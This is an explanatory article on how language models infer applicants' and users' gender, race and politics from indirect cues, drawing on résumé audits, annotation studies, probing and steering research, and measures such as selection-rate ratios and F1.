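# How language models infer identity and politics from inputs that do not state them, with evidence from hiring

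## What it means for a cue to be absent

Large language models produce text by predicting it one word or word fragment at a time. Employers and recruitment platforms use them to read job applications, score them and pick candidates to interview. Even if an application doesn't give the person's gender, ethnicity or political views, the model's output can depend on these traits, because the model assumes them or infers them from cues. A cue is any part of the input that is statistically associated with a trait of the person, such as a name, a hobby or a college. A stated cue gives the trait directly or is meant to signal it, as a pronoun or a party membership does.

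Screening software might remove the name, photograph, address and pronouns from the résumé of a software developer in Singapore. The résumé would still list a computing degree and four years of work on payment systems, and its last few lines would still say that the applicant speaks English and Mandarin, belonged to a robotics club and bakes pastries. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used details like these as markers in test résumés, with Mandarin for Chinese applicants, the robotics club for men and the pastries for women.

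A model can still infer a fair amount about this person. The degree and work history suggest someone in their twenties or thirties. Mandarin suggests Chinese ethnicity, but about 74% of Singapore's population is Chinese, so that would be the best guess even without the language line. The club and the pastries suggest different genders, and the occupation suggests a man. The text contains almost nothing about the applicant's politics, but a model can still produce an answer if asked.

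### Defaults, sparse inputs and residual cues

People call a trait "absent" from a text in three situations that work differently.

A default identity is the gender, ethnicity, age or politics that a model's output implies when the input gives no cue. For example, someone might ask a model for a short story about a software developer, and the model might make the developer a man of about thirty. Because the developer is fictional, the model can't be right or wrong about his identity.

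A sparse input gives a little information about a person and leaves much for the model to assume. A model asked to write a résumé for a nurse with ten years' experience has to make up schools, employers and hobbies, and it bases them on what it has learned about people who fit the few facts given.

The Singapore résumé is different because it contains plenty of information, some of which bears on the missing traits. Its references to Mandarin and pastries are proxies, meaning cues that do not state a trait but correlate with it closely enough to stand in for it. A proxy that remains in a document after someone removes the name and other identifying fields is a residual cue.

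Each deletion made to remove residual cues also makes the document sparser, which leaves more for the model to assume. It is also hard to say what a document without cues would look like. Tan and colleagues needed neutral résumés for comparison and cut the whole closing section, because almost any real hobby or language listed there would carry some association with a group.

### Where the associations come from

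A language model can learn that pastries suggest a woman without anyone teaching it the association. Training runs through an enormous number of passages, and each step adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that came next. If passages about baking continue with "she" more often than passages about building computers do, a model that encodes this link predicts better than one that doesn't, so training preserves the link.

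In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023), Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that tries to predict income from DNA. DNA encodes ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in countries such as the United States. The system would therefore rely on ancestry even though nobody designed it to.

But an association can be stronger in the training text than among actual applicants, because writers mention some people and hobbies far more than others, and fiction and advertising repeat familiar types. Developers then train the model further towards answers they consider desirable. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues warn in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that this later stage, which suppresses openly discriminatory answers, can leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. Knowing the associations in the training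 text is therefore not enough to tell which group a finished model will favour.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people apply for a software job and 20 of them are women. A baking hobby appears on 30% of the women's résumés, which makes 6, and on 5% of the men's, which makes 4. Ten résumés mention baking and six of those belong to women, so the chance that a résumé listing it is a woman's is 60%. Bayes' rule is the general form of this count:

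P(woman | baking) = P(baking | woman) × P(woman) ÷ P(baking) = (0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 0.60

Now suppose the model has learned exaggerated rates, with half of the women and only 2% of the men listing baking. The same rule gives 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.016), or 86%. The résumé is the same and the arithmetic is still correct, so the error comes entirely from the two rates.

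Both answers are stereotype-based inference, which means assigning a trait to a person from beliefs about groups, accurate or not, rather than from evidence about that person. The 60% is accurate because it matches the pile of applications, but four in ten of the bakers are men. Accuracy also doesn't make it fair to act on the answer. An employer who marks a candidate down for the believed average of a group is practising what economists call statistical discrimination, whether or not the average is right.

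The probability that an applicant who bakes is a woman also depends on the share of women among applicants. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, cite US figures for 2022 in which women made up 26.7% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations, 73.3% in education, training and library work, and 4.2% in construction and extraction. If applicants match these shares and the hobby rates stay at 30% for women and 5% for men, the probability is 69% in computing, 94% in education and 21% in construction. A model that assumes the same probability for every job will be badly wrong for some of them.

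A missing hobby can be evidence too. If a résumé has a hobbies section that doesn't list baking, the pool shrinks to 14 women and 76 men, and the chance that the applicant is a woman falls from 20% to about 16%. If someone has deleted the hobbies section from every résumé, the chance stays at 20%. A reader who can't tell whether the applicant left baking out or someone deleted the section may use the wrong figure.

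Several cues are easier to combine as odds. The odds that a person is a woman start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Baking is six times as common among the women, so it multiplies the odds by six and gives 6 to 4, the same 60% as before. A cue only twice as common among women moves the odds to 2 to 4, so a man remains the better guess. Five cues of that strength multiply the odds by 32, which gives 8 to 1, or 89%. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but gender is fairly easy to classify from a browsing history with many such small correlations.

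The multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent within each gender. Baking and cake decorating often appear together, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. Multiplying also compounds any exaggeration of each cue's strength. If the model treats each of the five weak cues as three times as common among women when the true figure is two, it puts the probability that the person is a woman at 98% instead of the correct 89%.

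### The correspondence audit

Bayes' rule gives the conclusion that a set of beliefs supports, but we need an experiment to find out whether a cue changes a decision. Real applicants differ in many ways at once, and any of those differences may explain a gap between men's and women's average scores. In a correspondence audit, researchers submit matched applications that differ only in a cue and compare the decisions.

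The best-known résumé experiment is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They usually sent four to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively African-American name. They collected the replies by voicemail. Because the names were assigned at random, they were the only systematic difference between the two groups. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names.

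The two economists used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to rank names by how much more frequent they were in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, 30 people to a name, and dropped names that many people did not associate with the expected race. Maurice and Jerome, for instance, were distinctively African-American by frequency but failed this test. A name's correlation with race in the population is of no use in an audit if the reader does not make the connection. They chose names over membership of a minority organisation because an affiliation may convey more than race. They acknowledge that the study counts callbacks rather than job offers, reaches only employers who advertise in newspapers, and measures reactions to distinctive names, which many African-Americans do not have.

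Researchers can apply the method to language models by replacing the employer with a prompt. In an early study from 2023, Veldanda and colleagues put the same sets of names on 334 real résumés and asked GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude whether each résumé suited a job category. They found no detectable gap by race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three large, comparatively diverse Texas universities so that it would not conflict with the name. The eight models they tested, all from 2023 and early 2024, generally rated the women moderately above the men and the minority candidates moderately above the White ones.

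Auditors can also ask a model what race and gender it inferred for an applicant, which was impractical with employers. Gaebler and colleagues ran this manipulation check, and in most cases the model's answer matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. Most of the failures came from the weaker models, which refused or gave an answer without a race or gender.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger audit, with 24,024 Black–White pairs of profiles for each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names. Gao and colleagues attribute the earlier null result of Veldanda and colleagues to résumés that differed in education and experience. This is doubtful because Veldanda and colleagues gave every résumé all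 four kinds of name. A likelier reason is that their test, which used 334 résumés and looked for gaps above 15%, would miss a gap of two points.

### The measures

A percentage-point gap is one group's selection rate minus another's. A selection-rate ratio is one group's rate divided by that of a comparison group, often the group with the highest rate. The same result can look quite different depending on which measure is used. The model rates below are approximations calculated from each model's overall callback rate and its gap.

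| Who decided | Higher callback rate | Lower callback rate | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers (Bertrand and Mullainathan) | 9.65% (White names) | 6.45% (Black names) | 3.20 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Gao and colleagues) | about 43.5% (Black names) | about 40.5% (White names) | 3.01 | about 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (Gao and colleagues) | about 92% (White names) | about 90% (Black names) | 2.12 | about 0.98 |

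The employers and Llama have nearly the same gap in percentage points, but it affects applicants very differently. When callbacks are rare, losing three points means losing a third of a candidate's chances. The ratio can also hide a disparity when acceptance rates are high. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted almost everyone, so its ratio is close to 1, but it rejected Black names about a quarter more often than White ones.

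US guidance treats a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign, which is known as the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind its part of the guidelines behind the rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review reported a projected date of November 2026 for final action. The ratio describes a result equally well without the agency's backing.

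Studies of inference mostly report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it runs from 0 to 1. In the worked example, a rule that labels every baker a woman is right for 6 of 10 bakers, a precision of 0.60, but finds only 6 of the 20 women, a recall of 0.30. Its F1 for women is 0.40. Accuracy would make the rule look better than it is, because the rule labels 82 of the 100 applicants correctly, but calling everyone a man would get 80 right. Many studies compute F1 for each group and average the results, which they call macro-F1. With two groups of equal size, random guessing scores about 0.5, so the gender score that Tan and colleagues report rises from roughly chance level without markers (0.47)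 to nearly perfect with all of them (0.98).

### From recoverability to a changed decision

Recoverability is how well a model or a person can name a trait from the text when asked to. Use means that the trait plays a part in how the model arrives at its score. An outcome gap is a difference in scores, interview rates or selection rates between versions of a document that differ only in cues. Recoverability does not guarantee use or an outcome gap, and much of the disagreement over bias in hiring models comes from assuming that it does.

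A model that correctly identifies an applicant's gender when asked may not use that information when it scores the application. Gaebler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on numerical representations of applications without names, pronouns, titles or colleges, and it could still predict race and gender quite accurately. The text therefore contained the information, but this result does not show whether a model rating the candidates used it. A model may also abstain when asked directly, answering that it cannot determine the trait, and still give scores that vary with the cue.

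To show that a model uses information about race or gender in its decisions, researchers have to intervene in the process. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) located patterns in several models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender, neutralised them, and found that gaps in interview rates shrank. If those patterns had played no part in the decisions, neutralising them should not have changed the gaps.

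A model can also use a cue without changing the final decision. If a cue lowers an applicant's score from 82 to 80 and everyone above 75 gets an interview, the applicant still gets one. Veldanda and colleagues found a related puzzle with stated cues. Claude was heavily biased against pregnant applicants when it judged full résumés, and it mentioned the pregnancy in 80% to 94% of the summaries it wrote. Yet when it judged those summaries, only one significant gap remained, for teaching jobs. The researchers found little evidence of bias even when they looked only at summaries that kept the sensitive detail, so its omission from other summaries does not fully explain why the effect faded. They suggest that a shorter text makes the relevant qualifications easier to attend to, but they could not look inside the models to establish the cause.

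An outcome gap is good evidence that the cue mattered, but weaker evidence about why. A robotics club may raise a score because it suggests that the applicant is a man or because it suggests that the applicant can build robots. The absence of a gap needs the same caution. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the model GPT-oss-120b showed no significant racial gap, yet it gave the two profiles different answers in about 12% of pairs, 1,382 times in favour of the White name and 1,421 times in favour of the Black one. It is unclear whether race played any part in these differences, because swapping in another name from the same racial group might have changed just as many decisions.

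Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring applicants. A correspondence audit that varies only names would correctly find no gap, but the applicant's group could still affect the score through the rest of the application. When they removed names and pronouns from the Texas applications they studied, the selection-rate ratios between groups hardly changed. Either remaining cues to group membership or real differences in qualifications could explain that result, and an audit of names cannot separate the two.

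## Identities assumed from neutral questions and conversations

A user can ask a model to rate how polite an email is without saying whose perspective it should take. People's politeness ratings vary partly with their age, race and education, so researchers have looked for a model's default identity by checking which groups' ratings are closest to its own.

### Whose ratings a model matches

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024), an early study, compared ratings from GPT-4o and Claude with those of human annotators, people paid to label text. The annotators had rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness and 3,717 emails for politeness on a five-point scale, and had described themselves in a questionnaire. The researchers measured the distance between the model's rating and each of three human ratings per text, then estimated how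 much of that distance was associated with the annotator's background.

Both models' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', by about 0.2 of a scale point on offensiveness and 0.15 on politeness. Gender made no detectable difference. The largest gap was for people without a high school diploma, whose politeness ratings were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from the models' than other people's were, but there were only 76 such ratings. Annotators' backgrounds explained little of the variation overall, and Schäfer and colleagues concluded that neither model had a clear default persona.

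A larger study, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026), put the same question to 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It used 43,402 ratings in which 971 annotators judged how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. The models included base models, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests.

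They also compared whole distributions, using the probability the model gave to each of the five answers and the spread of ratings within each group of annotators. Their measure, the earth mover's distance, is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. Suppose half of a group rates a comment 2 and half rates it 3, while the model puts all its probability on 3. Half the probability has to move one step, so the distance is 0.5. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is 4, so the similarity score is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875.

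The average score was higher for White annotators than for Black annotators, by 0.089 among base models and 0.047 among instruction-tuned models. This is like moving about 36% and 19% of the probability, respectively, by one step on the scale. Across all three tasks combined, every model was closest to college-educated annotators, but on offensiveness alone, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closer to people with a high school education or less. The gaps between men and women averaged less than 0.01.

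The sizes of these gaps depend partly on how many people rated each text. Five annotators' ratings are spread over several points on the scale, so a model can easily come close to them. A single annotator gives one point, which the model either matches or misses, and many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank a great deal and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps also shrank, but none reversed. We can therefore be fairly confident that the instruction-tuned models agree more with White annotators, but the two averages don't show that instruction tuning halves the bias.

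Agreement with a group also doesn't prove that a model assumes that group's identity. A model may match White annotators because its training text contains more judgments like theirs, without representing a rater of any race when it rates. And the method can't detect a default identity where the groups agree with each other. Men and women gave almost the same average ratings for offensiveness and politeness, so a model that pictured a man every time would match both about equally well.

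When the researchers told instruction-tuned models to answer as a woman, the models' offensiveness ratings rose by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, although real women's ratings were only 0.003 above the overall average. The models had evidently learned to associate women with taking offence, but the comparison without a stated identity did not reveal this association. Black annotators' ratings did show a real difference of 0.052, which the models exaggerated to 0.080.

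Researchers can also look for a default by stating identities one at a time and seeing which changes the answer least. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, had five models reply to a character in 100 invented social situations, with and without a stated identity, and measured how much the meaning of the reply changed. They report that the default persona is a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, atheist man with centrist views.

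But a label can leave an answer unchanged because the model makes little use of it. Irrelevant details can also change an answer. When Schäfer and colleagues told their two models to be a person with a certain house number, star sign and favourite colour, some of the changes were larger than those from stating race or gender. So the size of a change is a poor guide to what the model already assumed.

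### People invented from a personality test

A model asked to invent a person has to give them some identity, which makes its defaults easier to see. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe someone who fitted each set of answers. The questionnaire has 24 yes-or-no items, such as whether the person tends to stay in the background on social occasions. The prompt required each description to include eight attributes, including age, gender, race, religion and political orientation.

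| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White | Centrist | Progressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 29% | 99% | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 3% | 62% | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2% | 65% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 78% | 0% | 99% | 10% | 37% | 43% |

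These shares are averages over ten runs and hardly changed from run to run. All five models received the same questionnaires, so the answers can't explain why one model produced almost only women and another produced none. The models differed less on race. Most personas were White, and no model made more than 1% of its personas Black. The main exception was Claude, with 35% Asian personas. The typical persona was about 30 and lived in a large American city.

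GPT-4o had filled in the questionnaires for an earlier study, playing a group of people aged about 19, 79% of them women. When a later version of GPT-4o received the answers without the ages and genders, it made only 26% of the personas women.

Some of the uniformity may arise because the model picks the most likely race for each of the 826 personas separately. White people are a majority in the United States, so this method would make every persona White even if the model accurately estimated the White share of the population. The 99% in the table therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o assigns a 99% probability to a person being White. Picking the most likely option can't explain the gender results, since men and women are about equally common.

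To test how the models used the limited information in the questionnaires, Amidei and colleagues changed the answers so that every respondent had the highest score for psychoticism, a trait that this test associates with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 3% to 97% for Claude and from 29% to 89% for GPT-4o. The researchers know of no work linking a high psychoticism score to being non-binary or LGBTQ+, and they warn that the models may be treating these identities as pathological. Raising the neuroticism score instead increased the share of women among Claude's personas from 88% to 98%, which is consistent with human data showing that women score higher on neuroticism on average.

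### Asking a model to guess who is asking

*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested what 18 models would infer about the people asking 212 everyday questions, such as how to improve a credit score or what to know before going on a cruise. The researchers removed any question with a name, a pronoun or a cultural reference.

Panda and colleagues prompted the model to look for clues about the asker and choose between two options on each of five attributes: male or female, White or Black, low or high income, urban or rural, and low or high education. The main measure is the response rate, the share of questions for which the model named one of the options. Any other answer counted as an abstention. They hold that the right response rate is zero, since the questions contain no evidence about the asker.

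GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed each of the five attributes for close to 100% of the questions, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Most models guessed education, income and location more often than race or gender. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rarely guessed race or gender but guessed the asker's education for more than 95% of the questions. Larger models did not consistently abstain more often. Panda and colleagues think that developers' training choices matter more than size. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, abstained more often than Claude 3.5 Haiku, from a year earlier.

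The models that guessed usually described a White, urban, well-off, well-educated man. They seldom answered "Black" and almost never "rural". Their guesses about gender varied more. GPT-4.1 Mini labelled 157 askers male and 53 female, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 57 male and 82 female and abstained on the rest.

The models gave a reason for each guess. For the cruise question, a model chose "female" because planning a holiday in advance seemed feminine and "White" because more White people take cruises. It chose "high income" because of the cost, "urban" because cruise terminals are near cities, and "high education" because the person was looking for information. Across the models, reasons for "female" tended to mention care, empathy or travel planning, and reasons for "male" tended to mention technical subjects or an analytical tone. For many of the male guesses, the only explanation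 was that "male" was a neutral or statistically common choice. Several models described their guesses as speculation.

But asking for a guess may create the inference that the audit is meant to measure. The prompt offers two options and no "unknown", so a model that follows instructions will pick one. The same model might explain credit scores to a user without representing the user's gender. A response rate near 100% therefore shows that a model will guess when asked, but doesn't show that it guesses in ordinary use.

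Whether the questions are neutral is also debatable. They contain no stated cues, but their topics can be weak proxies for identity. One question asks how teachers can make online learning more engaging. The asker may well be a teacher, and women hold most American jobs in education, so "female" is a reasonable guess, though it is still an inference from a stereotype. DAIQ takes the absence of explicit markers to show both that a model has no evidence about the asker and that it should not guess, but these are separate issues.

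To test whether assumed gender affects ordinary answers, the researchers compared three models' answers to plain questions with their answers for a man and for a woman. The plain answer was usually slightly closer to the answer for the gender the model had guessed earlier. This held for both "female" and "male" guesses, so a general resemblance between plain answers and answers for men can't fully explain the result.

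The differences were statistically significant but small, between 0.01 and 0.03 on distances of about 0.9. The topic could also produce them without any assumption about the user. For example, a model may change its answer about prenatal care when the prompt includes the unusual detail that the user is a man. The answer to a prompt that doesn't mention gender would then be closer to the answer for a woman.

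Panda and colleagues next tried an abstention prompt, which told the models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" without clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. Most of the remaining guesses were of high education, although Claude 3.5 Haiku also kept guessing income and location more than the other models did. The prompt needs no retraining, but it both added an "Unknown" option and warned against stereotypes, so we can't tell which change reduced the guessing. A test that only added the option would show how many of the original guesses came from the forced choice.

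### Conversations with and without stereotyped content

A model that abstains when asked directly may still make assumptions without stating them. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) looked for such assumptions in *Reading Between the Prompts*. They studied implicit personalisation, in which a model adapts its answers to traits it has inferred about the user.

The researchers built about 14,000 conversations from templates to control what the user revealed. Each began with a greeting, followed by six rounds in which the user mentioned a food, drink, hobby or character trait and asked for advice. Neutral conversations mentioned things like bread, water and watching movies. In stereotyped conversations, every item was associated with the same group, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. The researchers collected 404 such items, mostly from social science articles, covering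 groups defined by age, gender, race and income. They tested three fairly small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

At several points in each conversation, the researchers asked the model directly about the trait, for instance "What is my race?" They also made requests where the trait would matter, such as a story about the user at a festival from their culture. They then looked inside the models using surprisal and a probing classifier. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, and is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that word. The group with the lowest surprisal is therefore the one the model rates as most likely to be named.

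A language model passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probing classifier, or probe, is a separate and much simpler program that tries to predict something from those numbers. A linear probe like the ones in this study computes a score for each group g:

score(g) = w(g) · h + b(g)

Here h is the list of activations, w(g) is the list of weights the probe learned for group g, and b(g) is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The probe predicts the group with the highest score.

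Neplenbroek and colleagues trained the probes on greetings in which the user either stated a trait ("Hi, I'm a Hispanic woman") or didn't ("Hi"). They followed each greeting with an unfinished sentence about one attribute, such as "I think the race of this user is", and recorded the models' activations. The probes learned to predict the stated group from these activations, or "no information" for the plain greetings. In the later layers, they correctly classified every greeting held back from training. The researchers then added the same unfinished sentence at chosen points in the full conversations and averaged the probes' predictions over the last five layers.

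The table shows the share of predictions that named each group after six rounds, first for neutral conversations and then for conversations containing stereotypes about that group.

| Group | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7.4% → 98.8% | 0% → 24.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Black | 28.1% → 87.0% | 0% → 13.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Hispanic | 0% → 89.0% | 0% → 53.8% | 0% → 5.4% |
| White | 7.9% → 26.3% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
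| Women | 35.6% → 92.6% | 0.1% → 20.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Men | 60.6% → 71.9% | 0.3% → 10.9% | 1.5% → 10.5% |

For Llama, the probe never predicted "Asian" in neutral conversations but did so in 24.6% of conversations where the user had talked about stereotypically Asian things. When the user asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in at most about 2% of answers. Llama, at least, named it more often when the request was indirect. It identified the user as Asian in 26% of answers after Asian stereotypes, compared with 2% after neutral conversations, and as Hispanic in 34% after Hispanic stereotypes, compared with none after neutral conversations. In one story, it sent the user to a festival with Korean street food and K-pop.

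The Llama results on race are the most convincing because the probe predicted no race in Llama's neutral conversations. Gemma's probe, by contrast, assigned a gender about 96% of the time when users had discussed only topics like bread and films, and it classed all of those users as children. Gemma may represent such users as children, or the probes may be unreliable after six rounds of conversation because they were trained on one-line greetings.

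It is also unclear whether a prediction of "Asian" describes the user or the topic of the conversation. Several messages about miso soup and similar topics will produce activations related to Asia, whether or not the model connects them with the user. The added sentence then prompts the model for the user's race, much as the DAIQ prompt does. The probe shows that the model has information it could use to answer, but the model may not have inferred the user's race before that sentence was added.

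The different measures also often disagree. After conversations containing Asian stereotypes, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian almost every time, but Gemma called the user Asian in only 0.2% of its indirect answers. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted keywords and would have missed, for example, a story set at Lunar New Year. In neutral conversations, the word for White had the lowest surprisal for Llama 99.6% of the time, while the word for Black had the lowest surprisal for Gemma and OLMo 98% and 94% of the time. These figures may reflect which word tends to follow "race" in the training text more than any assumed user. Because the result can change with the method, it is hard to say that a model has one default race.

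### When users say who they are

When the user stated an identity in the greeting and the rest of the conversation was neutral, the models mostly retained that identity. After six rounds, Llama's probe still predicted the right group more than 90% of the time for all four attributes, though OLMo's predicted the right gender only 44% of the time.

Discussing topics stereotypically associated with another group could weaken or override a user's stated identity. When users who said they were White discussed stereotypically Asian topics, Gemma's probe predicted "Asian" 68% of the time and "White" 32%. Llama's probe predicted the stated race for Asian, Black and Hispanic users, but it was less reliable for White users and for gender. It predicted "male" 39% of the time for women who discussed stereotypically male interests.

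Some of these assumptions appeared in the text users would see. When the topics were stereotypical of a gender other than the one the user had stated, Gemma's answers to indirect questions used the stereotyped gender between 8% and 26% of the time, depending on the combination. When asked directly about race, Gemma answered correctly for 72% of Black users after neutral conversations, but for only 18% after conversations containing Hispanic stereotypes. It never called these users Hispanic, but the stereotypes made it less willing or less able to repeat what they had said.

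Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct these errors by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. They took the probe's weights for the group that the user had stated, multiplied them by a factor N, and added the result to the activations in ten of the later layers:

new h = h + N × w(g)

The stated group became the one the model most expected in more than 77% of conversations, and the models mentioned it more often in their answers. This shows that these directions in the activations can affect what a model writes. However, too large a factor can make the text break down. When the researchers pushed Gemma too far towards "male" in a story about a user's hobby, it endlessly repeated phrases about a son.

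For users who had not stated an identity, the researchers steered towards "no information" instead, and this mostly failed. The rate of gender stereotyping in Gemma's indirect answers did fall, from 40% to 35% for female stereotypes and from 35% to about 28% for male ones. But the rate at which Llama named the stereotyped race rose from 26% to 32% for Asian stereotypes and from 34% to 42% for Hispanic ones. One possible reason is that the probe learned "no information" from bare greetings. Its weights may therefore represent the start of a conversation, and adding them would do little to remove what the model has since inferred about the user.

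## Résumés written from only a name or a gender

A model can usually answer a user's question without guessing who is asking, but to write a résumé from only a name, such as Keisha Towns or Chad Nichols, it has to make up the schools, employers, dates and skills. Any systematic difference between the résumés for two names then comes from what the model associates with those names.

### Careers invented from a name

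In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, then the most widely available version of GPT, to write résumés for 32 names and two controls, "Anonymous" and "Anonymized". There were four names for each combination of two genders and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and White). The model wrote ten résumés for each name and control, 340 in all. The researchers then coded every résumé by hand for education, years of experience, seniority and other details.

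The résumés the model wrote for women listed jobs with less experience than the ones it wrote for men. The model tended to put Asian men in computing jobs and Black and Hispanic women in service jobs. Its résumés for people with Asian and Hispanic names also included signs of immigration, such as non-native English or a degree or job from outside the United States.

The signs of immigration are the most striking result, because the researchers chose names that people don't usually take for an immigrant's. They took the names from a validated list, keeping only those that people strongly connect with the intended group. Two of the four names in each Black, Hispanic and Asian set were also "Anglo-sounding". Some résumés with signs of immigration would be realistic in a large collection, since many Asian and Hispanic Americans were born abroad, but a foreign degree would be false on the résumé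 of a user called Christina Wang who grew up in Ohio.

Every résumé included an undergraduate degree, and the median graduation year was 2018, which puts the typical applicant in their late twenties. That is close to the age of the personas that Amidei and colleagues obtained from personality questionnaires. Comparing names would not reveal these defaults, because they are the same for every group.

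Each combination of race and gender had only 40 résumés, all from one model, so the experiment is better evidence that these differences exist than of how large they are.

Armstrong and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score résumés that it had not written. They used one sample résumé for each of ten occupations: mechanical engineer, software developer, chief executive, financial analyst, secondary school teacher, cashier, human resources worker, nursing assistant, social worker and administrative assistant. Women's share of these jobs in the United States ranges from 8.5% for mechanical engineers to 92.5% for administrative assistants. For each occupation, they put each of the 34 names and controls on the same résumé and asked the model to rate it overall and estimate the likelihood of an interview and of hiring. They ran 50 trials because the model's scores vary between runs.

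The gaps were modest but statistically significant. Women scored lower in occupations where most workers are men, and people of colour scored lower than White people in the more White-dominated fields. GPT-3.5 did not score the résumés it had written, so the experiment couldn't show whether the thinner work history it wrote for a woman would have kept her from getting an interview.

### Writing and screening in 98 occupations

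Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan studied language models that both write and screen CVs. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) is the plan they registered in May 2024. The models would do both tasks with prompts that called the job seeker a woman, called the job seeker a man or left gender out. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the results in November 2026 as *Automating Inequality?*.

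The main experiment used six models to produce 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), or 60 per occupation from each model if they were evenly divided. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, a Russian news report on the study, lists the models, all much newer than GPT-3.5, as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek 3.2 and Mistral Large 3.

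The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The skills an occupation requires can also introduce a stereotype. Guilbeault, a researcher quoted by Stanford University (2025), gives the example of a construction job, where a model may emphasise whether the applicant can fix things and so reflect the stereotype that men are better at it.

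The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a classifier on the remaining text. It correctly identified the gender in the original prompt 81% of the time. This figure applies to text that models wrote for an assigned gender, and doesn't measure how often an employer could tell a real applicant's gender from a résumé.

The researchers assigned gender at random in the prompts and the careers were invented, so only the assigned gender could explain why the writing model described women differently. They could also change the gender given to the screening model while keeping the document the same.

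Antipov reports that when models screened résumés they had written for men and women, the scores depended on both the applicant's stated gender and the wording the models had chosen for each gender. To illustrate the two effects with invented numbers, suppose a résumé written for a man scores 80 when the screening prompt says the applicant is a man and 79 when it says the applicant is a woman. The résumé is identical, so the one-point drop comes from screening. If a résumé written for a woman scores 78 when the prompt says the applicant is a woman, the second one-point drop comes from the writing.

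In occupations where women hold no more than about 10% of the jobs, women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's. Where women hold more than 80%, their scores were higher than men's by about the same amount. The average gap across all the occupations was close to zero.

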